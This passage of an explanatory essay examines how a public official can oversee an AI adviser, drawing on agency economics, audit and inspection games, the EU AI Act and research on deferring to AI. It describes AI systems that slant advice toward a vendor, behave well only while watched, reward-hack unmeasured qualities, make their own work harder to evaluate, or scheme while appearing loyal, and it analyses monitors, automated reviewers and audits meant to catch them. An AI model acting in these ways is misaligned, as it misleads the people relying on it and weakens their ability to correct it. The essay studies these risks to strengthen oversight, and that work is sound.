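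3. Her preferences are consistent over time. This fails for an official who plans every January to start practising in February, and every February puts it off until March. Without an adviser, she would have practised simply by doing the work.
4. Her choice doesn't affect anyone else. This fails for nearly every public official.
5. The adviser doesn't change in response to what she does. This fails if it behaves well only while it expects her to check.

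Immorlica and colleagues show how the first assumption can fail. A professor writes a letter for a student, who is equally likely to be strong or typical. A strong letter takes 4 units of effort, so employers treat it as some evidence that the student is strong, and the professor's expected payoff is 4/3. An AI system then cuts the effort to 1. Because a strong letter is now easy to write for any student, employers trust it less, and the professor's expected payoff falls to 1/3. He would be better off if he could credibly promise not to use the system, but employers would have no reason to believe him.

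The second assumption can fail even if the adviser never says anything false. In another of their examples, a shopper can buy a safe product worth 0 or a risky one with two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The risky product is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise. An AI system knows both features but reports only one. It is designed to be rewarded for advice that seems helpful at the time, so it reports a good feature whenever there is one. A shopper who understands this learns from a good report only that at least one feature is good. The risky product is then worth 0 on average, the same as the safe one, so the accurate advice does not help her.

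Suppose the risky product is worth only 1.5 when both features are good. A shopper who understands the system ignores its good reports and loses nothing. But one who thinks it picked a feature at random sees an even chance of gaining 1.5 or losing 1, so she buys. She loses 1/6 on average per purchase and would have done better without it.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* shows what can happen when choices affect other people. Every firm's owner knows his AI agent's goals and buys as much AI capacity as suits him. The agent diverts some of that capacity from its intended work, and the more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a loss that hits everyone becomes. Each owner ignores his own effect on this risk because it is tiny. In the version with one sector, firms can therefore buy too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would leave people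 better off. In an example with two sectors, firms buy too little in one of them, so the proposition's failure doesn't always mean that people rely on AI too much.

### Sound decisions and a bad policy

A sound choice can also turn out badly. By the earlier calculation, the official who thinks her adviser has a 2% chance of failing each year is right to let her skill lapse. If the adviser then fails, the town loses 2,000 hours. That is still a loss, even though she should make the same choice again on the same evidence.

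The fifth assumption raises a harder problem, because every choice in a series can be right while the policy they add up to is wrong. Suppose she knows that the adviser slants ten of its 200 recommendations a week in its vendor's favour. Each slant wastes 15 hours, and a one-hour check always reveals it. She keeps the adviser because the other 190 recommendations are worth far more. Checking a random file saves 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 hours on average, which is less than the hour it takes, so she should skip the check. The same is true of every other file, so she checks none and loses 150 hours a week.

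Suppose also that the vendor must pay the state a fine of 20 times what it gained from each slant she finds. If the vendor knew that she would check 20 random files every week, it would expect to pay twice its gain in fines on each slant, and would do better to retune the system to stop slanting. She would spend 20 hours and save 150. But once the slanting stopped, her checks would find nothing, and each would seem to waste an hour.

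She therefore does better to skip the check on any single file, whether or not the adviser is slanting its advice. But she does much better with a policy of 20 checks a week than with none, because the vendor responds to her policy, not to what she does with one file.

If the official could have bound herself to 20 checks when she took on the adviser, failing to do so was a mistake, even though each decision to skip a check was sound. If she had no way to bind herself, she made no mistake but still loses 150 hours a week. In many offices nobody chooses the policy. It results from several officials' weekly choices over the years. Each official did her best with the files on her desk, but the town could have done better by giving them a rule.

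### When approving everything is a sign of trust

Someone who is dismissed as a "rubber stamp" because she approves everything her adviser proposes may still be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. As Aghion and Tirole's point about self-censorship suggests, the adviser may be proposing only what she wants.

Confusing these two situations can be harmful. A principal who has real influence but fears she is only a formality may start refusing good proposals to prove that she matters, until nobody can do any work on her behalf. A principal who has no influence may choose her adviser carelessly because she thinks she can always step in later. An organisation that examines every proposal at length before approving it also has a problem, since its members apparently don't trust or understand each other well enough to delegate.

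The official is probably in both situations at once. Her adviser will never recommend abolishing her department, because she would notice at a glance and refuse. Her power to refuse doesn't keep the favoured firm's prices down, because she can't see at a glance that they are too high. So the defence of rubber-stamping works for proposals she would recognise as bad, but her influence over those is no evidence that she has any over the rest.

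### Do the losses grow as the adviser gets cleverer?

If the official's losses stay small, they may be worth accepting for good advice. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how such losses could become catastrophic. He argued that machine learning improves people's ability to pursue goals they can measure quickly more than their ability to pursue the goals they really have. A system can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether he should. Investors who want to do good could end up with advisers skilled at making them think they have done it. In the second part of his story, systems that seek influence come to dominate, until people could not recover if many of those systems failed together.

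The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this doesn't fit what economists know about agents. An agent can earn agency rents, which are extra gains it gets because its principal can't see everything it knows and does. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and other losses grow roughly in proportion to the work, so that people who get twice as much done through agents also lose about twice as much. Research has found that agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, when results are noisy, or when they can easily coordinate with each other, but it has not found that cleverer agents are harder to manage, other things being equal. Most models assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are usually modest.

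Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom, and suspects that the child does better with more capable ones. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483, when his uncle Richard, who was supposed to govern for him, took the throne. One case is weak evidence against Hanson's claim, which is about the average. But a young monarch usually has other adults at court who can judge a minister's work. If AI systems became more capable than everyone, there might be nobody who could judge their work.

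The research on agency is weaker evidence about this than Hanson suggests. Economists have rarely modelled a principal who reasons less well than her agent. They usually assume that she knows every action the agent could take and that a court will enforce the contract, and small changes in assumptions can change their results a great deal. Hanson answers that people can make this kind of complaint about any theory, and that those who think AI is a special case should show why. He has a point about who should make the argument, but if economists have hardly studied less capable principals, those principals can't take much reassurance from the models.

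Agency rents also don't measure what an agent does with its gains. A bodyguard who saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer may have earned ordinary rents. Christiano doesn't think his story needs unusually high rents, because ordinary ones could add up. Suppose AI systems control 1% of the world's wealth, and each year 3% of the wealth people control passes to them. If total wealth grows by 5% a year, AI systems will control about 60% of it after 30 years, although people will have 73% more than they started with. Hanson could be right that people gain from each agent they hire even if Christiano is right that they end up with little influence over the future.

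Later work gives the agent's ability a larger role. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an AI agent by its preferences and its capability, meaning what it can do and what it knows. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work and an evaluation measures only some of them. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities unless it fully shares the principal's aims.

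In a simple version, two qualities are equally valuable, and effort e on either produces √e of it. If the evaluation measures only one, and the agent gives equal weight to its evaluation and to the principal's aims, it spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality instead of half. The principal gets about 95% of what she could have had. If a more capable agent simply has more effort to spend, she gets more of both qualities but still loses about 5%, as Hanson would expect.

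Wang and Huang also claim that the problem gets steadily worse as agents gain tools, because the interactions between tools multiply faster than evaluators can assess them. (Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190.) In the simple version, whether the problem worsens depends on how the evaluation distributes rewards. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable qualities and the evaluation measures one. If it rewards that quality only in proportion to its value, the agent has little reason to neglect the rest, and the principal loses about 0.5%. If it puts the reward for all 100 on that quality, she loses about 80%. Christiano's worry is much closer to the second case, since he expects powerful systems to pursue the few things that people can measure.

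Even then, a more capable agent leaves the principal better off as long as the evaluation stays the same. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would also make its work harder to evaluate, which could create a "capability trap" where further improvements leave the principal worse off. They offer a partial analysis and say they have not proved the conjecture. The option-value proposition implies that she could avoid such a trap by keeping the weaker agent, if she recognised the trap and the vendor still sold the older version.

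### If the adviser wants what she wants

Suppose the adviser shares the official's aims exactly, but she can no longer remove it. If only results count, she seems to have lost nothing, since the adviser does what she would have done with more time.

But the proposition used to defend her reliance on advice also gives her a reason to keep control. If having more options can't make her worse off, then giving up control, which removes her option to refuse, can't by itself make her better off. The option to refuse is valuable if her aims or the adviser's might change. If there is a 2% chance each year that their aims diverge, the chance that this happens within 35 years is about even, and by then she can't do anything about it. So even someone who cares only about results should want something in return for giving up control, though a good enough adviser might provide it.

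The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that she has already lost something, whatever happens later. On his view, freedom requires that nobody dominates you. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes is not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any time.

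Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligent AI that is kind to people. He argues that people would be like pets, whose owners may treat them well but don't have to. Following Pettit, he holds that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest how it is used, and check it when they are not convinced. He thinks even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone would not be enough, because the AI could still harm people if it wanted to. He concludes that if AI research really might lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it.

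*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that much simpler systems, the algorithms behind advertising and social media, already threaten this kind of freedom because they can influence people who have little power over them. With software like the official's, the vendor is more plausibly the dominating party, since it can change what the system recommends without asking her. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes legal scholarship that counts being "made vulnerable to abuse" as a drawback of delegating to an agent whose decisions the principal can't easily observe. The official is vulnerable in this way even if the agent never abuses its position.

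On Pettit's view, it matters a great deal whether an official can still dismiss her adviser. While she can, she has a way to contest what it does, although this is of little use until she notices a problem. Once she can't, she depends on the goodwill of the adviser or its vendor. Two officials might get excellent advice for fifty years and never want to reject any of it, even though only one of them could have dismissed her adviser. Someone who counts only results would see no difference between them, but Pettit would say that only the official who could have dismissed her adviser was free.

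Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow that some domination may be worth accepting. He imagines a future in which people, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligent AI or is close to having one. He thinks a friendly AI that could stop them would be better, even though it would dominate them, than one that could never act against their interests. Parents also have power over their children that the children can't control, and children would probably be worse off if nobody had it. Luck suggests that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to step in for the right reasons. He adds that someone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God doesn't exist.

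Luck's examples show that freedom from domination can be worth giving up, but not that nothing is lost by giving it up. They involve people who are about to do something terrible or are too young to look after themselves, and the official is neither. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. People would have to judge that before they lost the ability to correct the AI, which would be hard because a disloyal adviser could act loyal until then.

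The official might still decide that good advice is worth losing her independence. If the decisions affected only her, that might settle the matter for someone who thinks people may trade freedom for other things. But she approves permits and contracts on behalf of a town. Pettit holds that citizens must be able to challenge every interest and idea that guides what the state does. If an applicant appeals against a refusal and the official can neither judge the adviser's reasons nor overrule it, the applicant has also lost the ability to challenge what guided the decision, without having agreed to give it up.

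## What kinds of human oversight would still work?

The argument so far rules out human oversight in which a person must approve every recommendation but has no time to examine most of them. A second signature or a sterner warning would not give the official more hours, so nine bad recommendations would still get through each week. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Other kinds of oversight could still work if they make better use of her 20 hours, or change what the adviser can do or what it gains by slanting its advice.

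### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the company that provides such a system must enable overseers to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

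These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

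The official could satisfy Article 14 and still sign 180 files unread. She knows her adviser's record and how much she relies on it, understands its recommendations, and can refuse any of them.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether making overseers aware of automation bias is enough. They also point out that this duty falls on the provider, although the bias depends partly on workload and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. Another article of the Act requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles together could oblige the organisation to act on the bias as well. They fear that providers may otherwise do no more than add a notice telling overseers that the bias exists.

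A court would also struggle to tell whether anyone had broken the rule. One bad decision rarely proves bias, and people may disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but the employer might still judge the selection fair. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the times at which overseers made their decisions for signs of inattention. The official would look inattentive because she approves most files in seconds, but she does this to spend her time where it does more good.

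The General Data Protection Regulation, an older European law, comes closer to addressing who has real authority. It restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing of their data. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about credit scores that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on a machine's earlier output, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. By that test, many of the approvals the official gives to individual applications without reading them would probably count as automated decisions.

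Regulators could also test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how effective overseers are. The official would pass a checklist. But suppose an inspector mixed 100 recommendations known to be bad into her files over a few months. If she spent an hour checking each of a random one in ten files, and those checks found four out of five errors, she would catch about eight of the 100.

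### Audits under a binding rule

An audit is a check made under a rule fixed in advance, whether or not the particular case seems to need it. Economists analyse audits with the inspection game, in which one party decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to inspect.

Suppose the adviser, or the vendor that tunes it, gains 1 whenever a slanted recommendation gets through and loses 9 whenever an audit exposes one. If the official audits a share a of the recommendations, slanting one brings the adviser

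(1 − a) × 1 − a × 9 = 1 − 10a

on average. Slanting stops paying once she audits 10% of them. In general, the audit rate she needs is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty, so a penalty of 99 would let her audit only 1%.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of the vendor's fine, that each slanted recommendation wastes 15 hours and that a one-hour audit always reveals it. She would again want to stop auditing once the adviser stopped slanting. Without a binding promise to keep auditing, in equilibrium she audits 10% of recommendations and the adviser slants one in 15. At that rate of slanting, an audit saves one hour on average, exactly the time it takes. The adviser slants about 13 recommendations a week. She catches one or two, and the other 12 waste 180 hours, in addition to the 20 hours she spends on audits.

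If she could bind herself to audit slightly more than 10%, the adviser would stop slanting and she would lose only the 20 hours. She audits almost the same amount either way, but loses a tenth as much when the adviser can be sure she will keep auditing.

So the town council has to keep the rule in place through years when the audits find nothing. It could set the audit rate itself and give the work to an auditor outside the official's office. It should not pay the auditor by the number of errors found, because successful audits find very few. It would also have to avoid cutting the budget after three years without findings, since the audits may be the reason there were none.

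Audits deter best when everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as wrongdoing. Aghion and Tirole contrast their own model, where checking discourages an adviser from working, with models of embezzlement or tax evasion, where more checking always makes people behave better. An inflated price could be a clear offence if there is a market price to compare it with. Leaving the ferry out of a comparison of bridges would be much harder to penalise, because nobody has a complete list of the options an adviser should mention.

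Audits that often miss slants deter less. If an audit catches only one slanted recommendation in five, the official has to audit half of all recommendations to have the same effect, which would take 100 hours a week. A larger penalty could make up for this, but an auditor may not be able to tell a slant from an honest mistake. If both draw a heavy fine, even a vendor that wants to serve the town may tune its system to say nothing whenever it isn't sure.

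An adviser might not respond to penalties. Fines have no effect on software itself, and the vendor may not know about the slant or how to remove it. A 10% audit then stops only a tenth of the bad recommendations, as the official's checks already did, but it also measures the adviser's error rate. If she audits 20 random files a week for a year, about 1,000 in all, and finds errors in 5%, the true rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. If the true rate doubled to 10%, she would expect to find about 20 bad recommendations in ten weeks instead of ten, which is a good reason to investigate. She could then go back through similar files or replace the adviser. If she audited only files that looked suspicious, she would learn much less about the rest.

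She can also examine results in bulk. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who correct single outputs as they appear from those who look for patterns over days or weeks, such as a system treating one group worse than another. The official might need a day to tabulate the year's contracts by firm and price, and the table could reveal the favoured firm's advantage even if each file looked normal. She could not tell from the table whether the firm won so often because it was better. For that, she would still need to compare the results with those of a town that uses a different adviser, or check some of the contracts in full.

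### Saving attention for what cannot be undone

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends matching oversight to features of the task, including how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone could undo it. It contrasts drafting an email with sending one, and places stricter requirements on irreversible acts such as deleting a database.

Whether a mistake can be undone can matter more than its size. Suppose a bad decision would waste 100 hours if it stood. If the official has a 90% chance of noticing the mistake within a month, and could then undo it at a total loss of five hours, the expected harm is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 hours. That is below her threshold of 25 hours, so she should approve the decision without reading it. If she could never undo it, the harm would be 100 hours and she should check it first.

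Aghion and Tirole call a related arrangement contingent delegation. The adviser can start a project without approval, but the principal may evaluate it later and stop it, at a cost c. She steps in only when the loss from letting it continue is greater than c. Presidents and company managers hold authority on similar terms. A legislature can impeach a president and a takeover can remove managers, but both procedures are too burdensome to use over small disagreements.

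Suppose a small project that doesn't suit the official would waste ten hours, a large one would waste 100, and reversing either would take 30. She leaves the small ones alone and reverses the large ones she finds out about. The main benefit with an AI adviser is that she doesn't have to examine a project before it starts, and she may know more by the time she looks. A human adviser would also keep some of the initiative that constant interference would discourage.

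The danger is that c may rise. Suppose that after five years only the adviser understands how the projects fit together, and reversing one now takes 120 hours. The official will reverse nothing, because even a bad large project wastes only 100 hours. She still has the right to step in, but in practice she has delegated completely. She might not notice, since she rarely reversed anything before. The town could check for this by running the office without the adviser for a week each year and measuring how much the work suffers.

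The harm from small decisions can also add up. Ten thousand permits that each waste an hour do as much harm as 100 ruined contracts that each waste 100 hours, although no single permit would justify a check. Overseers who reserve their attention for large decisions therefore still need to audit some of the small ones.

Human overseers should also use an agent's recent mistakes to decide where to focus their attention. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent whose errors cluster because it keeps working from its earlier mistakes. In one recorded session, a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found it. Later, the agent reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already read the code that contained it.

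They represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily makes others more likely. In a version with one type of incident, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t_k),

where μ is the normal rate, t_k is the time of an earlier incident, and φ is its effect, which fades. Suppose that reading one step of an agent's work takes a minute and always reveals an error. If 1% of steps normally contain an error, reading one is worthwhile only when an error would waste more than 100 minutes. If the rate jumps to 10% just after an error, it is worth reading any step where an error would waste more than ten.

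Yan and colleagues found that accounting for earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones in two sets of records from AI agents. They call this evidence exploratory, and their test on coding sessions included only 52 incidents. They then simulated a supervisor who chooses how carefully to check, when to take over, and when to let the agent resume, with a penalty for each change of control. The learned policy did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout.

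In their model, the supervisor sees incidents promptly. They note that if she finds out late, errors can pile up before she takes over, and steady supervision may be more valuable. This would be a serious problem for the official, because an overpriced but sound bridge never produces an incident she could see. Even when a failure is visible, people may relax too soon, as some programmers seemed to do after a single correct task.

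### Limiting what the adviser may choose

The official can also restrict the adviser's choices beforehand. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this in the 1970s and 1980s as the delegation problem. In this problem, a principal who cannot pay an agent according to results decides which actions to allow, and the agent picks among them.

In the earlier grant example, the right amount is between nothing and £1 million, and the adviser would always give £100,000 too much. Suppose the official lets it decide any amount up to £900,000. When the right amount is less than £800,000, the cap makes no difference. From £800,000 upwards, the adviser always gives £900,000, which is £100,000 too much when the right amount is £800,000, exactly right when it is £900,000, and £100,000 too little when it is £1 million. On average, these errors are smaller than the constant £100,000 error she would get without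 the cap.

If an adviser's bias b is at most one half, the best cap is 1 − b, in millions of pounds. This cap reduces her expected loss from b² to b² − 4b³/3.

| Adviser's bias | She listens and decides | She delegates without a cap | Best cap | She delegates with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | £900,000 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | £800,000 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | £700,000 | 0.054 |

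A cap helps most when the adviser might be badly biased. In the earlier example, where the adviser had a four in five chance of a bias of 0.1 and a one in five chance of a bias of 0.65, handing over the decision led to an expected loss of 0.093. A cap of about £700,000 reduces this to 0.037, even though the official doesn't examine any grants or find out which kind of adviser she has. If the adviser had no bias, the same cap would increase her expected loss by 0.009, because it would block some large grants that were right.

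The cap works only if she knows whether the adviser prefers to give too much or too little, because an adviser that prefers to give too little would need a minimum instead. The cap also doesn't correct errors within the limit, so in the first example every grant below £800,000 is still £100,000 too generous. Limits are easiest to set on quantities such as money, time or access to files. It is much harder to write a limit that stops an adviser from leaving out the ferry.

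The official might want to test an AI system before deciding how much freedom to give it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* studies the case where she knows neither the system's aims nor its abilities. A system can do badly on a test on purpose, but it can't pass one that is beyond its abilities. If more capable systems are also less biased, she can give more freedom to those that do well. Weak and biased systems can't earn that freedom, and she does as well as if she had known each system's aims and abilities.

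If more capable systems are more biased, the buyer would want to give less freedom to those that do well. A capable system would then have reason to do badly, so she would learn nothing from its results. Her best option would be to set the same limits for every system. These conclusions come from a deliberately simple model in which she knows how capability and bias are related, but not where a particular system stands. A real buyer may know neither.

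### Cheaper checks and automated reviewers

Limits and audits both work better when checks take less time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* gives formal verification of code and mathematical proofs as examples of work that people can delegate without trusting whoever does it. A program can confirm that each step of a proof follows. The official could similarly require the adviser to attach its calculations in a form that a simple program can check. This would catch a wrong total but not a missing option, and most of her work has no answer that a program could confirm.

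For less precise work, having a second AI system review the first could help a great deal. Suppose an automated reviewer flags eight of the ten bad recommendations each week, along with 5% of the 190 good ones. The official then has time to check all 17 or 18 flagged files. If her check finds four out of five errors, she catches more than six bad recommendations a week instead of fewer than one.

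Anthropic's results also suggest this, since its reviewer blocked most of the dangerous commands that its testers approved. But a reviewer this good also gives the official less reason to check the files it doesn't flag, so on those files she now defers to the reviewer instead of the adviser. Only two of about 182 unflagged files contain bad recommendations, so checking one is worth her time only if a bad recommendation would cause at least 114 or so hours of harm, up from 25.

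This may be a good exchange, because testing a reviewer can be easier than testing an adviser. She can give it old files she already knows are good or bad and count how often it is right. But this tests it only on errors that somebody noticed. If the same vendor supplied both systems, the two bad recommendations that pass each week might both favour that vendor, and neither her test nor her checks of flagged files would show it. A reviewer from a different vendor would help, provided that training on the same material hadn't taught it to miss the same errors. She should also keep a few of her random audits for unflagged files.

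The reviewer may have to be weaker than the adviser, because people can trust only systems they can still assess. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* describes a model in which oversight by a weaker system still works. The weaker system doesn't know the right action, but it knows how biased the stronger system is and chooses how to reward it. If the designer restricts those choices in the right way, the stronger system takes the action that is best for people, even if the weaker one is also biased in a way nobody knows. The result depends on the weaker system correctly identifying the stronger one's aims, and nobody can yet be sure that any reviewer can do this.

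### Practice that keeps skill alive

All these remedies need people who can still judge the work. An audit is no deterrent if the auditor has forgotten how to price a bridge, and the right to take back control is little use to someone who cannot do the job. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate overseers, train them to recognise their own fatigue, and give them work that preserves their skills.

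The official could practice while auditing by deciding some files herself before she sees the recommendation. This would also make the audit more independent. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before they form their own. If this adds half an hour per file and she does it for four of her 20 audits each week, she would decide 200 cases a year without help, which would take about 100 extra hours. In the same time, separate practice at an hour per case would cover only about 100 cases.

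That may not be enough to keep her skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with the same rate of forgetting as in the earlier example, doing a fixed tenth of the work herself would leave her with a skill of only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and doing half would leave her with a skill of one third. These numbers don't show how much practice a real official needs, but they suggest that an occasional exercise could look like a safeguard while preserving very little skill.

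Practice also cannot preserve a skill that people never had. If AI systems begin to do work that nobody has ever been able to judge, people will have to decide whether to rely on them anyway.

### Handing over on purpose

A handover is a deliberate choice to let AI systems make decisions that people can no longer check. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by Redwood Research in February 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that handovers will become hard to avoid because, as AI systems improve, people who insist on making decisions themselves will fall further behind those who don't. He also expects that sufficiently capable systems could defeat any precautions designed to hold even if the systems were working against people.

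Full deference, as he describes it, would mean that AI systems do almost all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside dangers and choosing strategy. He mainly considers a case where people have to hand this work over quickly because rival AI projects or other threats leave little time. He thinks full deference is probably the best strategy in that case, though he doesn't argue for this in the essay.

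Greenblatt requires that the systems are not scheming, meaning secretly working towards aims of their own. They must also be competent and try to do what people want on long, confusing tasks where nobody can check the result, including research into how to make AI systems trustworthy. Finally, they must make their successors wiser and more trustworthy, as well as more capable.

He calls a situation where this happens a "Basin of Good Deference", because a system that starts out good enough would keep getting better. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first system builds an untrustworthy successor. If the risk stays at 1% for each generation, the chance that every successor is trustworthy after 50 generations is about 61%. If each generation halves the risk for the next, the chance stays at about 98% however many generations follow. But if the risk doubles each time because more capable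 systems are harder to get right, the chance falls to about 18% after seven generations.

Greenblatt would therefore hand over to systems only a little more capable than the work requires, and probably no smarter than the best human experts. He thinks weaker systems are less likely to scheme, easier to oversee, and less able to seize power. These systems might still think more than 30 times as fast as people. People could also hand over some tasks before others. If the systems were good at safety research but poor at strategy, people would keep making the strategic decisions for a while.

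People would make such a handover at a time they had chosen, after testing the systems and while they could still refuse, whereas the official becomes dependent gradually.

Greenblatt has serious doubts about his own proposal. He writes that handing over in a rush would be extremely dangerous and that it would be much better to gain more time for safety work. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, and worries more that it may be very hard to reach. He tentatively suggests that if the first handover goes well and the project has a lead of about a month over others, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the dangers. That figure is his own judgement, and he adds that people probably won't know beforehand how much time the systems need. He also concedes that the essay doesn't make clear what a safe handover requires.

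One objection is that Greenblatt's conditions may be impossible to confirm. People can test a system only on work they can judge, and then have to assume it will behave equally well on work they can't. An enemy adviser with a good record would pass such tests, and so might an honest system that fails on unfamiliar problems. Greenblatt mostly sets aside the danger of an enemy adviser because he assumes others have solved scheming and anything else that would make tests very misleading. That lets him concentrate on the remaining problems, but his essay doesn't show how people could know when it is safe to begin deferring.

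Others may question whether the handover is unavoidable. Greenblatt's case rests on competition, and the earlier example of the two firms suggests that governments can sometimes change what competitors gain by being careless. If the leading developers and their governments agreed to wait, and each could see that the others were waiting, falling behind would matter less. Greenblatt would welcome more time, so he might agree with much of this. The disagreement is about how likely such a deal is and what to prepare for if it fails.

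The systems he describes would also accept correction from a group of people or a human-run institution, such as part of the US government. People would still make the largest long-term decisions, including how to govern the Earth. But others might reasonably ask why that group should have this power over them. Its members would also have to know when to use it, even though nobody could check the systems' work. Even if the systems never refused an order, they might still describe the problem, propose the options and predict the results. The group would have to notice what was missing from a plan for the whole world, which is harder than noticing the ferry missing from a comparison of two bridges, as the official failed to do.
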